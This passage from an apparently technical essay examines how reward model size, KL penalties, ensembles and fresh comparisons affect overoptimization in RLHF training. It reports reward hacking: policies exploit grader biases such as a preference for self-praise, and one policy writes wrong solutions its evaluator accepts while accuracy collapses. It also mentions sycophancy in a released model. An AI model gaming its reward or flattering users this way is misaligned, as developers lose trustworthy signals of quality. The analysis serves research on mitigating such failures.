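At a KL distance of 4, the policy trained with the stronger reward model has only about 10% more gold reward, which a developer could easily miss in noisy human ratings. At a distance of 100, it has nearly four times as much as the other policy. Reward model size hardly matters in short runs, so a developer who always stops early might not learn that it matters in longer ones.

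Early stopping also depends on a measurement that falls when quality does. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experimenters gave graders known biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Policies began to exploit these biases at widely varying times, and in two settings they never did, possibly because the behavior was too rare for them to discover. Some of the affected policies barely declined on general tests such as ArenaHard, so a developer who watched only those tests could stop training much too late.

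#### KL penalties

Meta set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.01 for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies, and to 0.005 for the 34-billion and 70-billion ones. Suppose that reward rises by c for each unit of d, the square root of KL distance, as it did early in Anthropic's runs. With a penalty coefficient of β, the policy then maximizes

cd − βd², which peaks at d = c/(2β)

Halving β doubles d and so quadruples the KL distance. If c were 0.2, a value made up for illustration, a policy would settle at a KL distance of 100 under Meta's stronger penalty and 400 under the weaker one. Meta's runs may have ended long before reaching either distance, and OpenAI had found that a larger policy moves a shorter distance in the same number of steps. Still, comparing Meta's small and large policies can't isolate the effect of policy size, because the penalty changed too.

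#### Fresh comparisons

Anthropic and Meta both retrained their reward models on comparisons of responses from recent policies. The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues shows that this can help even without a larger dataset.

Their best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds, so its final reward model had about four times as much data as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first-round model. They were the same size as that model and had the same amount of data, and the policy restarted from the same supervised checkpoint, so the improvement came from which responses were in their training data.

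The average scores made the later reward models look better than they were. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that the two diverged again at large KL distances in every round. This divergence matters because a policy learns most from unusually high scores, which have little effect on an average.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several reward models together. If k models have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the error variance of their average score is

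σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error by 40%, and averaging more models can't reduce it by more than 50%. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers.

A more cautious method uses the lowest score from several reward models as the reward. Suppose three models give one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another answer 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The first answer has the higher average, but the second gets the higher reward because its lowest score is 0.5 rather than 0.1. A policy trained this way earns a high reward only when every model scores its answer highly, so it gains little from an answer that only some of them overrate.

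Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores worked no better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, all the methods improved, and ensembles that used the average or minimum score improved most. By the fourth round, these ensembles had nearly caught up with the method that pooled all the comparisons. In this experiment, ensembles were a poor substitute for larger reward models, because they became useful only when their members were larger.

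Ensembles also make it harder to tell from a developer's report how large its reward models are in total. An ensemble of five 7-billion-parameter reward models has 35 billion parameters, but a report might mention only "7-billion-parameter reward models".

#### Verifiable rewards and other restraints

Giving a weak evaluator the correct answers for a few prompts can make it much harder to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator answered questions about each of the policy's solutions, and those answers determined the reward. After long training, the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse without changing the evaluator's size.

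This approach worked on reasoning problems, where solutions are either right or wrong. It may do less to reduce flattery or mentions of goblins, because the correctness of a mathematics answer doesn't show whether its tone is good. DeepSeek mixed rule-based rewards with preference rewards in the last 400 steps of R1's training but still kept that phase short, so it evidently didn't rely on the mix alone to limit overoptimization.

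DeepSeek also included the reasoning that led to each reward in the preference data for DeepSeek-V3's reward model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this helped to reduce reward hacking on some tasks.

More recent research adds restraints during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested changing penalties on counseling and creative writing. Policies trained on the reward model alone got higher scores from it but eventually did worse on separate benchmarks. With the penalties, quality improved for much longer and finished above the other policies' peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses rubric dropout, which removes a random subset of criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing. Both methods aim to let a policy train against a given grader for longer before quality falls, which is also the main benefit experiments have found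 from making the grader larger.

### Selection and confounding

Developers mostly publish the training recipes that worked. Suppose a small reward model ruined half of the training runs that used it, and a large one ruined a tenth. If developers published only the successful runs, both reward models would appear to work every time. Readers would need the number of discarded runs to see the difference, and developers rarely report it.

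The published failures are also a biased sample, because only some companies both described a failure and gave the reward model's size. Anthropic and DeepSeek did, and in both cases the reward model was as large as the company's main policy, but this doesn't show that large reward models are more prone to failure. OpenAI described two failures without giving the grader's size, so neither helps to compare small graders with large ones.

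Cost affects the choice of grader too, as it did for InstructGPT. A company short of compute may also train for fewer steps, which reduces overoptimization, or collect fewer comparisons, which increases it. The systems with the fullest disclosures differ in nearly everything at once:

| System | Largest policy | Reward model | KL coefficient | Other restraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 6 billion | 0.02 | Fixed run of 256,000 episodes, pretraining mixed in |
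| Anthropic, 2022 | 52 billion | 52 billion | 0.001 | Fresh comparisons about once a week |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 70 billion (inferred) | 0.005 | Fresh comparisons, early stopping |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion total | 671 billion total, for helpfulness | 0.001 in the first stage | 400 steps of preference rewards, rule-based rewards |

Even the KL coefficients aren't directly comparable between developers. Meta rescaled its rewards to a standard spread before subtracting the KL penalty, so its coefficient of 0.005 may have constrained the policy more or less than the same coefficient would elsewhere.

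Safeguards also hide some of the differences between reward models. A developer who sees signs of overoptimization will stop training sooner, strengthen the penalty or collect new data until the policy looks acceptable, while a developer with a better reward model may train longer. Both end up with a usable model, so comparing only the released models shows little effect of reward model size.

#### The case that small graders are good enough

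For years, developers have used small graders to train models that people use. People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and Meta has since used small graders alongside a larger one for its consumer chatbots. These companies had strong reason to notice if a small grader was ruining their models, and they could have afforded a larger one. Much of this evidence comes from people rather than from a gold model, which could share the proxy's mistakes.

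This is good evidence against the claim that RLHF fails whenever the reward model is much smaller than the policy. But a larger reward model might still have produced a better policy. In the early-stopping example, both reward models improve the policy they start with, but the stronger one can improve it much more.

Popularity is also a weak test for mild overoptimization. The sycophantic GPT-4o did well with users who tried it before launch, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release. A small grader could have caused similar but milder faults in other models without anyone tracing them to the grader.

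Most of the successful runs with small graders were also short. A small grader that worked for InstructGPT's 256,000 responses might not work for the millions that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

The later move toward full-size graders also doesn't show whether smaller ones would have worked. A model that grades itself needs no extra memory for a separate grader, so its developer has little reason to test a smaller one.
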